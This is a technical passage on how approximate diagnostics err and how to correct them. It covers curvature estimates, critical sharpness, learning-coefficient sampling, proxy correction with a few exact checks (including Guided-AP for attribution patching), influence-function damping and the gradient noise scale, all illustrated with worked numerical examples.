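Hutchinson's error is random, equally likely to raise or lower the average, and it shrinks as the number of vectors grows. Stopping power iteration early causes a systematic error, which pushes every estimate in the same direction, so averaging does not remove it. The quantity $v^{\top}Hv$ never exceeds the largest eigenvalue, whatever the starting vector, so the average of a thousand short runs is still too low. K-FAC's structural error is also systematic.

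Small batches of data bias estimates of the Hessian's largest eigenvalue upwards. Suppose a dataset has two examples, with Hessians $\text{diag}(2, 0)$ and $\text{diag}(0, 2)$. Each has a largest eigenvalue of 2, so averaging the two estimates gives 2. But the Hessian of the average loss is $\text{diag}(1, 1)$, whose largest eigenvalue is 1. The trace has no such bias, since it is 2 for each example and for the average loss.

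The spread of a curvature estimate across repeated runs measures only random error. To look for systematic error, a researcher can change a setting, such as the batch size or the number of iterations, and see whether the average moves. A stronger test is to compare the estimate with a known answer.

### Critical sharpness

Computing the largest eigenvalue of a large language model's Hessian is difficult in practice. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, explain that iterative solvers can take hundreds of products, and that fast implementations of attention usually don't support second derivatives. They use a proxy that needs only the loss. The critical learning rate $\eta_c$ is the smallest learning rate at which the next training step would raise the loss, and critical sharpness is

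$$\lambda_c = \frac{2}{\eta_c}$$

The search for $\eta_c$ starts from a guess and doubles or halves it until one value lowers the loss and another, twice as large, raises it. It then halves the interval between them four times, which locates $\eta_c$ to within about 3%. Each trial takes one forward pass, and the search usually takes five or six passes in total when it starts from the previous measurement.

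This numerical error is small next to the systematic difference between critical sharpness and the largest eigenvalue. If the loss is quadratic and the model trains by gradient descent, critical sharpness is

$$\lambda_c = \frac{g^{\top} H g}{g^{\top} g}$$

This is an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by how much of the gradient lies along each eigenvector. It is at most the largest eigenvalue, and reaches it only if the gradient points along the direction of highest curvature. For the Hessian $\text{diag}(100, 1)$, whose largest eigenvalue is 100, a gradient of $(1, 1)$ gives 50.5 and a gradient of $(1, 10)$ gives about 2. Critical sharpness can therefore change by a factor of about 25 with no change in the Hessian.

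Kalra and colleagues compared critical sharpness with the largest eigenvalue on small networks trained to classify CIFAR-10 images. When each step used the full dataset, the largest eigenvalue rose gradually to the stability threshold, while critical sharpness stayed nearly constant at first and then jumped to the threshold. With smaller batches, both rose gradually from the start.

They also trained transformers with about 100 million parameters using AdamW, an optimiser that scales each parameter's step separately, so the reference quantity is the largest eigenvalue of a Hessian rescaled in the same way. Critical sharpness and this eigenvalue responded similarly to the learning-rate schedule, and both rose when the learning rate fell near the end of training. However, critical sharpness settled below the stability threshold, as the weighted average would suggest. They plotted the curves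 but did not report a correlation or an average error.

They then measured critical sharpness on saved copies of OLMo 2 7B. It fell quickly early in pretraining, then rose through the rest of pretraining and the following stage. They had to make two approximations. They used batches about 60 times smaller than in training, and because they did not have the optimiser's saved state, they rebuilt it by running 100 steps without updating the model.

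In the smaller transformers, the two measures moved in the same direction over most of training, which supports reading this result as a broad rise in curvature. It does not support reading the values as estimates of the largest eigenvalue, or assuming that the Hessian changed when the measure suddenly jumped. The full-batch experiment is a counterexample to that assumption. To the extent that the quadratic formula holds, each value is a lower bound on the largest eigenvalue, so a high value shows that the eigenvalue is also high, but a low value shows little. A gradual change in the gradient's direction could also produce some of the rise in the 7B model, and computing a few exact eigenvalues from early and late checkpoints would help rule this out.

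Critical sharpness may be the better of the two measures for training stability, because a researcher who wants to know how large a step the model can take needs $\eta_c$ itself. Kalra and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the critical learning rate reached 40 divided by the largest eigenvalue, 20 times the usual threshold.

They also tested a version of the measure against a practical outcome. They calculated updates from mixtures of mathematics and general web text, then measured how large each update could be before the model's loss rose on each of several tasks. The limits for the different tasks converged when web text made up about 70% of the mixture. In actual training runs, about 60% web text gave the best compromise between mathematics and general knowledge. The closeness of these figures is encouraging, but it comes from one comparison on one model.

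### Estimating the local learning coefficient

The learning coefficient depends on a volume in a space with millions of dimensions, which nobody can measure directly. Lau and colleagues estimate it by sampling parameters $w$ near the trained ones, $w^*$, with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-n\beta L(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right)$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset, $\beta = 1/\log n$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of a pull towards $w^*$. The estimate is the average rise in loss, multiplied by $n\beta$:

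$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\right)$$

To see why this works, ignore the pull and suppose the loss in one direction is $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$. A larger curvature $h$ makes the loss rise faster but keeps the samples closer to the minimum. The two effects cancel, and the direction contributes exactly $1/2$ for any $h$. A direction where the loss is $w^4$ contributes $1/4$, and a flat one contributes nothing. With the pull, a quadratic direction contributes

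$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{h}{h + \gamma/(n\beta)}$$

so the pull acts like damping in an influence score and lowers the contribution of shallow directions.

The usual sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), takes noisy gradient steps on random batches, much as Bayesian influence functions do. Its step size can make the estimate too high or too low. For example, with the Hessian $\text{diag}(100, 1)$, $n\beta = 1$, exact gradients and no pull, the true coefficient is 1, and each direction should contribute 0.5. At a step size of 0.01, the steep direction contributes 0.67, because each step adds its noise all at once and the gradient corrects for it only on later steps. The shallow direction has reached only 0.20 after 50 steps. The total is then 0.86, and it eventually settles at 1.17. In between, it passes through the correct value of 1 while both contributions are wrong. Averaging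 more runs of the same length would not reveal these errors.

*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) tests whether using random batches in SGLD adds error to the estimates. On a small ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, it compares SGLD with a slower sampler that uses the full dataset and rejects some steps to correct for numerical error. The estimates agreed for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. The true coefficient of this network is unknown, so the two samplers could still share an error, such as one from stopping too early.

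### Validation on deep linear networks

Deep linear networks multiply their input by several weight matrices in sequence, with no nonlinear functions between them. They can compute only what a single matrix can, but their loss has complicated flat regions, and mathematicians have derived a formula for their learning coefficient. Lau and colleagues generated about 100 random networks at each of several sizes, and 54 at the largest, which had about 100 million parameters. Their estimates closely followed the theoretical values. But the formula gives the lowest coefficient among all of a network's best solutions, while Lau and colleagues measured at a randomly chosen one, so the theoretical value was strictly a lower bound on the coefficient they were estimating.

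Hitchcock and Hoogland removed this ambiguity by constructing solutions whose exact coefficient they could calculate. They distinguished special solutions from generic ones. In the two-weight network with a target of 0, every point on either axis is a solution. Special solutions are like the origin, where the axes cross, and typical generic solutions are like the other points on the axes. The researchers tested special solutions in networks with up to 100 million parameters, but generic ones only up to about 10,000, because calculating the true coefficient became too slow.

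In the small networks, SGLD's estimates were too low at special solutions and accurate at generic ones. Two samplers that adapt the step size for each parameter, as the optimisers RMSProp and Adam do, gave estimates that were clearly too high at generic solutions and at most slightly too high at special ones. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this pattern. Two samplers that use momentum did best overall in these networks, but the adaptive samplers did better at special solutions in the largest of them.

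These errors matter most when a researcher uses the coefficient to detect stages of training. Suppose the true coefficient rises from 100 to 120 as a model moves from a special solution to a generic one. SGLD might give 90 and 120, and an adaptive sampler 100 and 130. Both estimates would rise by 30 instead of 20, and the wrong figure would look reliable because the two methods agree.

### Whether the settings carry over to transformers

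Lau and colleagues say that their advice on choosing sampler settings comes largely from linear networks. The settings they used for other models were quite different.

| Model | Step size | Pull $\gamma$ | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear network, about 1 million parameters | $5 \times 10^{-8}$ | 1 | 50,000 |
| Linear network, about 100 million parameters | $2 \times 10^{-8}$ | 1 | 50,000 |
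| ResNet18, image classification | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 1 | 2,500 to 3,000 |
| Two-layer transformer, 3.3 million parameters | $10^{-3}$ | 100 | 200 |

The step sizes are not directly comparable, because the right value also depends on $n\beta$, which multiplies the gradient. But the table shows that the values don't carry over from one model to another. Even among linear networks, Lau and colleagues had to tune the step size separately for each network size.

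Their diagnostics are more likely to carry over. They recommend running the sampler until the loss stops rising and discarding the earlier samples. They also calculate how often a sampler with a correction step would accept each move, and aim for 90% to 95%. A lower rate suggests numerical error and means the step should be smaller, although the paper's text mistakenly reverses this adjustment.

Testing a sampler on linear networks does not test it on some of the flat regions that a transformer may have. In a linear network, the coefficient is always half the number of directions that lead away from the set of solutions. In other models it can be lower. For example, with the loss $w^4$, one such direction contributes $1/4$ instead of $1/2$.

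Hitchcock and Hoogland tested SGLD and the RMSProp-style sampler on single attention heads in a four-layer transformer. The RMSProp-style sampler gave more consistent curves over training at different step sizes. It also failed visibly when the step size was too large, while SGLD could return plausible but wrong numbers. Both properties make the RMSProp-style sampler easier to tune, but they don't show that its estimates are accurate, because the true values are unknown and a sampler that always overestimated by the same amount would look just as consistent.

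Another test of the estimator doesn't require knowing the true coefficient. Multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by a constant and dividing the next layer by it leaves both the function and the true coefficient unchanged. Lau and colleagues varied this constant across eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate stayed the same within its statistical error. They had to adjust the sampler by hand for each constant, so the estimator can pass this test but may not with ordinary settings.

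### Sharpness at a finite distance

The eigenvalues and the trace describe an infinitesimally small neighbourhood, which may be the wrong scale. The losses $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2$ and $0.05w^2 + 10w^4$ have curvatures of 1 and 0.1 at their minimum, so the first looks sharper. But estimating the curvature from the rise in loss at a distance of 0.5 on either side gives 1 and 5.1.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, compared both kinds of sharpness across image classifiers trained with different settings. They first scaled the Hessian by the size of each parameter, which makes it the same for the equivalent settings $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$. They estimated its trace with Hutchinson's method and its largest eigenvalue with Lanczos iteration. Their finite-distance version of the trace is

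$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[L(w + \sigma |w| \odot \delta) - L(w)\right]$$

where $\delta$ contains independent standard normal numbers and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. As $\sigma$ shrinks, this approaches half the trace. In their main results, $\sigma$ is 0.5, so the typical change to a parameter is half its size.

They paired each sharpness measure with a measure of complexity, such as the length of the parameter vector (the parameter norm) or the size of the network's outputs (the function norm). Whenever one model was lower than another on both measures, they checked whether it also had a smaller gap between test loss and training loss. The table shows the percentage of these cases in which the gap was not smaller, so lower is better. Measures unrelated to the gap would give about 50%.

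| Model | Complexity measure | Infinitesimal trace | Finite-distance trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, no batch normalisation | Parameter norm | 61.0% | 3.0% |
| ResNet18, no batch normalisation | Parameter norm | 49.5% | 3.4% |
| ResNet18, no batch normalisation | Function norm | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| WideResNet, no batch normalisation | Function norm | 27.7% | 31.3% |
| One vision transformer setup | Parameter norm | 24.5% | 39.5% |

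Measuring at a larger distance often helped a lot, while the choice between the trace and the largest eigenvalue usually mattered much less. But most of the benefit disappeared when the complexity measure was already good, and in the last two rows measuring at a larger distance made the results worse.

The finite-distance trace at $\sigma = 0.5$ is best understood as a separate reference quantity, not as an approximation of the trace. A precise Hutchinson estimate would have reproduced the infinitesimal column, including its 61%. Cheng and colleagues also chose the distance by comparing several on the same models they used to judge the results, so a researcher who adopts 0.5 for a language model should first check it on models that weren't used to choose it.

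## Correcting a proxy with a few exact measurements

Researchers can use the exact measurements that test a proxy to correct it as well. If the proxy's errors are similar on measured and unmeasured items, a correction fitted on the measured items will bring the proxy's values for the others closer to the reference quantity.

### Adding the average residual

Suppose a researcher wants the average effect of $N$ components and has computed the proxy $g_i$ for all of them. They pick a random sample $S$ of $n$ components, measure the exact effects $\Delta_i$, and add the average residual to the average proxy:

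$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} (\Delta_i - g_i)$$

This estimate is correct on average even if the proxy is bad, because a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the average residual. A bad proxy only makes the estimate noisier. When $N$ is much larger than $n$, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is about $\sigma_e/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the residuals. Averaging the exact effects alone gives a standard error of about $\sigma_\Delta/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_\Delta$ is the standard deviation of the exact effects.

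If the exact effects have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error from 100 checks without the proxy is $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.10$. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.3, the correction lowers the standard error to 0.03. Reaching 0.03 without the proxy would take about 1,100 checks.

The proxy acts as a control variate, a quantity whose average is known and which is correlated with the quantity being estimated. If the checked components happen to have proxy values that average 0.08 above the average for all components, the average of their exact effects is probably too high by a similar amount, so the formula subtracts 0.08 from it.

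Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the "difference estimator". *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to medians and regression coefficients, using any machine-learning model's predictions as the proxy. The basic method assumes that the checked and unchecked items come from the same distribution, and that nobody used the checks to build the proxy.

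### Fitting a slope

Adding the average residual can also increase the standard error. In the example above, a proxy that is always three times the true effect ranks every component correctly, but its residuals have a standard deviation of 2, which raises the standard error from 0.10 to 0.20.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, deal with this by multiplying the proxy by a slope $\lambda$:

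$$\hat\mu_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S}\Delta_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} g_i\right)$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 0 ignores the proxy, setting it to 1 gives the previous formula, and setting it to $1/3$ corrects the tripled proxy exactly. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the proxy is biased. For large $N$, the best $\lambda$ is the slope from regressing $\Delta$ on $g$, $\text{Cov}(\Delta, g)/\text{Var}(g)$. This choice multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between proxy and exact effect. A correlation of 0.95 cuts the standard error by about 69%. A correlation of 0.5 cuts it by only 13%, about as much as adding 33 checks to an existing 100.

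In practice the researcher has to estimate the slope from the checks. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic write that their method always improves on using the checks alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, point out that this guarantee holds only as the number of checks becomes large, while the method is most valuable when checks are scarce. For normally distributed data, they show that a fitted slope helps only if the correlation exceeds

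$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}$$

The threshold is 0.24 for 20 checks and 0.10 for 100. Below it, the error in the slope adds more noise than the proxy removes.

Using the same checks to fit the slope and to estimate the average also biases the estimate slightly and tends to make confidence intervals too narrow. A researcher can avoid the bias by fitting the slope on half of the checks, applying it to the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the results. But each slope then comes from fewer checks, which raises the threshold for 20 checks from 0.24 to 0.35.

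### Which errors a constant can repair

A researcher who wants a shortlist of components needs accurate individual scores as well as an accurate average. Engineers face the same problem when they correct fast simulations with a few slower, more accurate ones. *Review of multi-fidelity models* (2016) distinguishes additive corrections, which model the difference between the two simulations, from multiplicative ones, which model their ratio. In the simplest case, an additive correction is a constant offset and a multiplicative correction is a constant slope.

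Suppose four components have exact effects of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The table shows the mean absolute error of three proxies before and after fitting each constant by least squares.

| Proxy values | Uncorrected | With an offset | With a slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 2.25 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

An offset corrects a bias that all the items share, and a slope corrects errors proportional to the proxy. Neither much reduces the errors of the last proxy, which alternate in sign. Its average is already exactly right, so a check of the average would miss them.

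Fitting both constants together lowers the last proxy's error only to 0.80, and the components are still ranked in the wrong order. The fitted slope is 0.6, so the improvement comes from moving every estimate towards the average.

According to *Multi-Fidelity Surrogate Based on Single Linear Regression* (2017), a negative or extremely large fitted slope indicates a risky prediction, which may result from an unsuitable proxy or too few exact measurements. In Bae and colleagues' twenty deletions, influence scores had a correlation of −0.55 with retraining, so the fitted slope would be negative. Applying it would reverse the ranking of all training examples based on twenty noisy measurements.

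### Guided-AP within one prompt

Attribution patching's gradient-based estimates often have errors that an offset can repair. Zhang and colleagues built Guided-AP, published in October 2026, on this observation. In their main experiments on single prompts, they allowed 256 exact patches for each layer of MLP neurons and used them as follows:

1. Estimate every neuron's effect by attribution patching and sort the neurons by the size of the estimate.
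2. Divide the sorted list into eight equal groups and draw eight neurons at random from each. Patch these 64 neurons, called the pilot, exactly.
3. Compute the median of the pilot's residuals.
4. Spend the other 192 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates outside the pilot.
5. Use the exact effect for every patched neuron, and add the pilot's median residual to the estimates for all the others.

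The alternative is to skip the pilot, patch only the neurons with the largest estimates, and leave the rest uncorrected. Zhang and colleagues prove that Guided-AP lowers the total absolute error, compared with this alternative, by exactly

$$H - E - C$$

Here $H$ is how much the best offset would reduce error on the unpatched neurons. $E$ is the part of $H$ lost because the pilot's median differs from that offset, and $C$ is the error that the pilot's patches would have removed if the researcher had used them on the largest estimates. The pilot therefore reduces error on net when $H$ exceeds $E + C$. This happens when most residuals share a sign and lie close to their median.

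On factual completion with Gemma-2-9B, the results imply that the best offset would have reduced the error by about 27.4% of the alternative's error. The pilot's imprecision reduced this gain by 0.8 points and the diverted patches by about 0.3, leaving 26.2%. A researcher can't compute $H$ in advance but can get some indication of it from the pilot. If about half of the pilot's residuals are positive and half are negative, the median will be near zero and the correction will achieve little.

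The table shows how much Guided-AP lowered the mean absolute error compared with spending the same running time on the largest estimates.

| Model | Neurons per layer | IOI | Factual completion | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 14,336 | 17.4% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17,408 | 24.0% | 12.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25,600 | 17.3% | 17.5% | 13.7% |

The improvement is consistent. On Gemma, Guided-AP had the lower error on at least 96 of 100 prompts for each task. It also used exact patches for only 1% of the neurons in each layer of the largest model.

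But attribution patching was already accurate for these neurons. On a subset of the Gemma prompts, its total error was 1.4% to 1.8% of the total size of the exact effects, and Guided-AP reduced this to between 0.7% and 1.2%. Both Guided-AP and the alternative found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so a researcher who only wants a shortlist would gain little from the correction. The experiment also doesn't show how well an offset would work when attribution patching is badly wrong, as it was for some of the most important attention heads that Zhang and Wang studied.

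Errors this small are also sensitive to rounding. When Zhang and colleagues scored the same Gemma estimates against exact effects from a more precise calculation of the model's output, the gain on IOI fell from 17% to 10%. When they also used the more precise values for the 256 patches, the gain was 16%. Rounding therefore doesn't fully explain the shared error, but measuring the patches imprecisely reduces the gain from correcting it.

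The time saved depends on the accuracy a researcher needs. On IOI, Guided-AP brought the error below 1% in 2.1 seconds per layer, while patching only the largest estimates took 16.4 seconds. On verb agreement, patching the 32 largest estimates brought the error below 1% in a third of the time Guided-AP took. On factual completion, Guided-AP's error stayed at 1.2%.

### Why the checks must be representative

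The pilot uses patches that could otherwise go to the neurons with the largest estimates. Zhang and colleagues tried dropping the pilot, using all 256 patches on those neurons and fitting the offset to their residuals. This raised the error in eight of nine combinations of model and task, compared with patching the same neurons and applying no offset. On Gemma, the error nearly doubled on IOI and rose by 80% on verb agreement. On the Qwen models, it was 1.4 to 3.9 times the error without an offset.

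Suppose 100 neurons have large estimates and residuals of −0.5, while 900 have small estimates and residuals of 0.02. Fitting an offset on the 100 largest gives −0.5, and adding that to the other 900 raises their error from 0.02 to 0.52. A random pilot sample of 64 neurons would include about 58 of the 900, so its median residual would be 0.02, which is the right offset for them.

Using the median also matters because a few neurons have very large residuals, which distort the mean. With the same pilot on Gemma, the gain on IOI was 17% with the median and 5% with the mean. The number of checks mattered much less. Pilots of 16 to 128 neurons all lowered the error, and sampling neurons uniformly at random worked about as well as sampling equally from the eight groups.

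### Guided-AP across prompts

Guided-AP can also estimate a separate correction for each component from earlier prompts and apply it to new ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each model and task, they made 1,600 exact patches across 50 calibration prompts. They averaged each patched head's residuals and added the result to that head's average estimate over 100 new prompts, on which they made no exact patches.

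The table shows how the error in the average effects changed, calculated from their results.

| Task | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Factual completion | −75% | −79% |
| Verb agreement | −19% | −25% |
| IOI | +5% | +52% |

The improvement on factual completion is large, especially since the calibration patches covered only 13% to 18% of the heads. Most of the error evidently came from a few heads that attribution patching misestimated in the same way across prompts. The reductions on verb agreement are not statistically established.

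With Qwen2.5, the correction worked very well on factual completion but made the estimates much worse on IOI. Zhang and colleagues consider this result consistent with selection bias. On each calibration prompt, they patched the heads with the largest estimates, so they measured a head mainly on the prompts where its estimate was unusually large.

Suppose a head has a residual of −0.5 on the one prompt in ten where its estimate is large, and 0 on the rest. Its average residual is −0.05, but calibration records only the −0.5. Adding −0.5 to the average estimate increases the error from 0.05 to 0.45. The correction has the right sign but is ten times as large as it should be. In general, a correction reduces the error only if it has the same sign as the average residual and is less than twice its size.

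A second version of the method gives some support to this explanation. It replaces the exact patches with random estimates of curvature that cover every head on every calibration prompt, so it involves no such selection. It lowered the error by about 8% on IOI with Qwen2.5 and by 46% on factual completion, where exact patches did very well. The two versions also measure different things, so the comparison doesn't prove that selection caused the failure. Repeating the calibration with randomly chosen heads would test this directly.

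Zhang and colleagues also used the earlier prompts to predict which heads would have the largest errors on new prompts, and patched those heads exactly. This requires predicting the size of a head's error rather than its average. A head whose error alternates between 1 and −1 has an average error of 0, so no constant can correct it, but it should be among the first heads patched. With 16 patches per prompt, and counting the computation used for calibration, this selection lowered the error by 12% on IOI with Qwen3, but raised it by 20% on factual completion with the same model and by 29% on IOI with Qwen2.5.

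Calibration also takes a lot of computation before it brings any benefit. Zhang and colleagues project that, where correcting average effects helped, it would save as much computation as calibration used after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. Selecting heads by predicted error would need 1,900 to 24,000 prompts to do the same with the smallest number of patches. For an analysis of 100 prompts, patching the largest estimates directly was always better.

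### Checking some items more often than others

A researcher can concentrate checks on items that are likely to have large errors and still get an unbiased average, provided that every item has a known chance of selection. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, check item $i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and divide its residual by that probability:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(g_i + \frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}(\Delta_i - g_i)\right)$$

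where $\xi_i$ is 1 for a checked item and 0 otherwise. An item with a 10% chance of selection counts ten times when it is chosen, which makes up for the times when it isn't.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 components have a residual of 1, the other 900 have a residual of 0.1, and the researcher can check about 100 components. Checking each component with a 10% probability gives a standard error of 0.031 for the estimated mean residual. Making the probabilities proportional to the residuals, about 53% for the large ones and 5% for the small ones, reduces the standard error by about half, to 0.016.

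In practice the researcher has to guess which items have large residuals, and a bad guess can make the estimate less precise. If the components with small residuals are mistakenly made ten times as likely to be checked, the standard error in this example rises to 0.095. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores can make the method noisier and its confidence intervals wider. Giving every item a minimum probability of being checked limits this loss of precision.

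Reweighting cannot fix a correction fitted only on the items with the largest estimates, because the other items had no chance of being selected. The researcher has to plan for reweighting before choosing which items to measure exactly.

### Choosing damping without retraining

The damping in an influence score is also a fitted constant, but unlike an offset or a positive slope, it can change the ranking of the training examples. Fitting it to retraining results takes much more compute, since each exact check requires training a model.

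*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng et al., 2025) measures how much hyperparameters affect several attribution methods. It tests the methods on a small digit classifier, a ResNet-9 image classifier and GPT-2, and evaluates their scores by LDS with 50 retrained models. For one influence method, raising the damping from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-2}$ tripled LDS. The best settings also varied between datasets and models, so copying a value from an earlier paper is risky.

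The choice of damping matters less in some cases. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* reports tests of four influence methods on a two-layer network, with damping between 0.005 and 0.1. Two of the methods gave nearly constant correlations with retraining over this range, and the other two were somewhat less stable. However, the range covers only a factor of 20.

Wang, Deng and colleagues also developed a way to choose the damping $\lambda$ without retraining. They derived a condition under which a little more damping still improves the scores. It compares two numbers, both normally between 0 and 1, and more damping helps if the first exceeds the second. The first depends on retrained models, so the researcher doesn't know it. The second needs only the finished model:

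$$\xi_\lambda = \frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1 t_3}}, \qquad t_k = \nabla f^{\top}(F + \lambda I)^{-k} F\, \nabla f$$

Here $\nabla f$ is the gradient of the query and $F$ is the empirical Fisher matrix. The indicator $\xi_\lambda$ is low when the damped inverse acts very differently on the directions that matter to the query, and approaches 1 as damping makes its effect on them more similar. For $F = \text{diag}(100, 1)$ and a query gradient of $(10, 1)$, $\xi_\lambda$ is 0.20 without damping, 0.50 at $\lambda = 2$ and 0.96 at $\lambda = 10$.

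For each candidate damping value, the method averages the indicator over a set of test examples. It then picks the value whose average is closest to 0.5. In the example, the chosen damping value is about 2.

Wang, Deng and colleagues tested the method in six settings, using two types of influence score. Four settings used handwritten digits, with logistic regression and a small network each tested under two ways of handling gradient projection. The other two were a ResNet-9 on images and a transformer trained on piano music. The chosen damping generally gave a much higher LDS than no damping, and in many cases it was close to the best value. They also tried setting the damping at a fixed position among the eigenvalues of $F$, such as the median, but no single position worked well in every setting.

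The theory supports only part of this procedure. It concerns Pearson correlation over all subsets of a given size, whereas LDS uses Spearman correlation on a sample of subsets. The proof that some damping helps assumes that test examples have gradients similar to those of the training data, and that the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of $F$ is small enough. It also treats the trained parameters as a minimum of the loss, as the influence formula does. Wang, Deng and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions do not always hold strictly.

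Wang, Deng and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.5 because it worked in all their experiments, not because the theory implies it. It replaces a number that would require retraining to compute. The threshold is therefore also a fitted constant, and the six settings are not an independent test of it. The researchers report that 0.4 and 0.6 work about as well, because the indicator changes quickly with damping in that range, so the exact threshold probably matters little in similar settings. None of the six settings used a text model, so a researcher who applies the method to a language model should still compare a few damping values by retraining, at least on a smaller version.

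## When agreement on one setup holds on another

Researchers seldom have the compute to check a proxy on every model they study. They check it on one setup and rely on it elsewhere, which works only if a given proxy value corresponds to the same reference value, on average, in both setups. This correspondence can fail even when both quantities keep their typical sizes. Suppose four components of one model have proxy values of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and exact effects that match them. In a second model, the proxy values are the same, but the exact effects are 4, 3, 2 and 1. The proxy now ranks the components backwards, although the average and spread of each quantity are the same in both models.

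Some uses of the proxy need less agreement than this. If the exact effects in the second model were 10, 20, 30 and 40, and a multiplier fitted on the first model gave estimates of 1, 2, 3 and 4, every estimate would be a tenth of its true value. A shortlist based on the proxy would still be right, because the order is the same.

### What can change the relation

A proxy omits part of the diagnostic it approximates, and its agreement with that diagnostic changes as the omitted part grows or shrinks. The omitted part can change with training stage, since the curvature that the Gauss-Newton matrix omits shrinks as a network fits its data. It can also change with the size of the intervention. In the example of a model that predicts an average, influence scores underestimated the effect of removing a group, and the shortfall grew with the size of the group.

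An approximation's accuracy can depend on the task even when the model stays the same. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Guided-AP's correction from earlier prompts improved the estimates for factual completion but made them worse for indirect object identification (IOI). Scale matters particularly for searches, because a wrong candidate is more likely to score highly when there are more candidates.

A model's architecture determines which functions lie between a component and the output, and therefore how badly a linear estimate fits. Relevance patching agreed with exact patching much better in GPT-2 small than in Qwen2-7B, but the models differ in size and training data as well as architecture, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference was responsible.

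The optimiser is easy to overlook because many proxies depend only on a model's current parameters and gradients. Such a proxy has the same value for two optimisers starting from the same parameters, even if further training goes very differently.

### The gradient noise scale

Researchers have checked the gradient noise scale on more setups than most other proxies, though it isn't specific to alignment. It predicts how many examples to use in each training step. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but beyond a point called the critical batch size, extra examples mostly waste compute. Finding that point directly takes many training runs.

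McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived a prediction from a single point in training. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss over all the data and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the individual examples' gradients. The average gradient over a batch of $B$ examples then has covariance $\Sigma/B$. If the loss is roughly quadratic with Hessian $H$, the expected loss after a step of size $\eta$ is

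$$L - \eta |G|^2 + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\left(G^{\top}HG + \frac{\text{tr}(H\Sigma)}{B}\right)$$

Choosing the best step size for each $B$ lowers the loss by

$$\frac{\Delta L_{\max}}{1 + \mathcal{B}_{\text{noise}}/B}, \qquad \mathcal{B}_{\text{noise}} = \frac{\text{tr}(H\Sigma)}{G^{\top}HG}$$

where $\Delta L_{\max}$ is the improvement from a step with no noise. A batch of size $\mathcal{B}_{\text{noise}}$ achieves half of it. Well below that size, doubling the batch almost doubles the progress per step, and well above it, doubling the batch achieves little.

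This formula needs the Hessian, so researchers usually compute the simple noise scale instead:

$$\mathcal{B}_{\text{simple}} = \frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2}$$

The simple noise scale needs only the lengths of gradients from a small and a large batch. Training spread over several devices provides both with almost no extra computation, since the gradient on one device comes from a small batch and the average over all devices comes from a large one. The simple noise scale is the proxy, the exact noise scale is the reference quantity, and the critical batch size is the target effect.

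The two formulas agree if $H$ is a multiple of the identity. Otherwise, the constant linking them is

$$\frac{\mathcal{B}_{\text{noise}}}{\mathcal{B}_{\text{simple}}} = \frac{\text{tr}(H\Sigma)/\text{tr}(\Sigma)}{G^{\top}HG/|G|^2}$$

The numerator is the average curvature, weighted by how much noise lies in each direction. The denominator is the curvature along the gradient, which is also what critical sharpness measures under gradient descent. The constant therefore depends on the gradient's direction, as the table shows for $\Sigma = I$ and $H = \text{diag}(1, 100)$.

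| Gradient | Simple noise scale | Exact noise scale | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1) | 1.98 | 50.5 | 25.5 |
| (0.1, 1) | 1.98 | 1.01 | 0.51 |

The proxy is the same in both rows, but the reference quantity differs by a factor of 50. A researcher who fitted the constant 25.5 on the first gradient and used it on the second would predict 50.5 when the true value is about 1.

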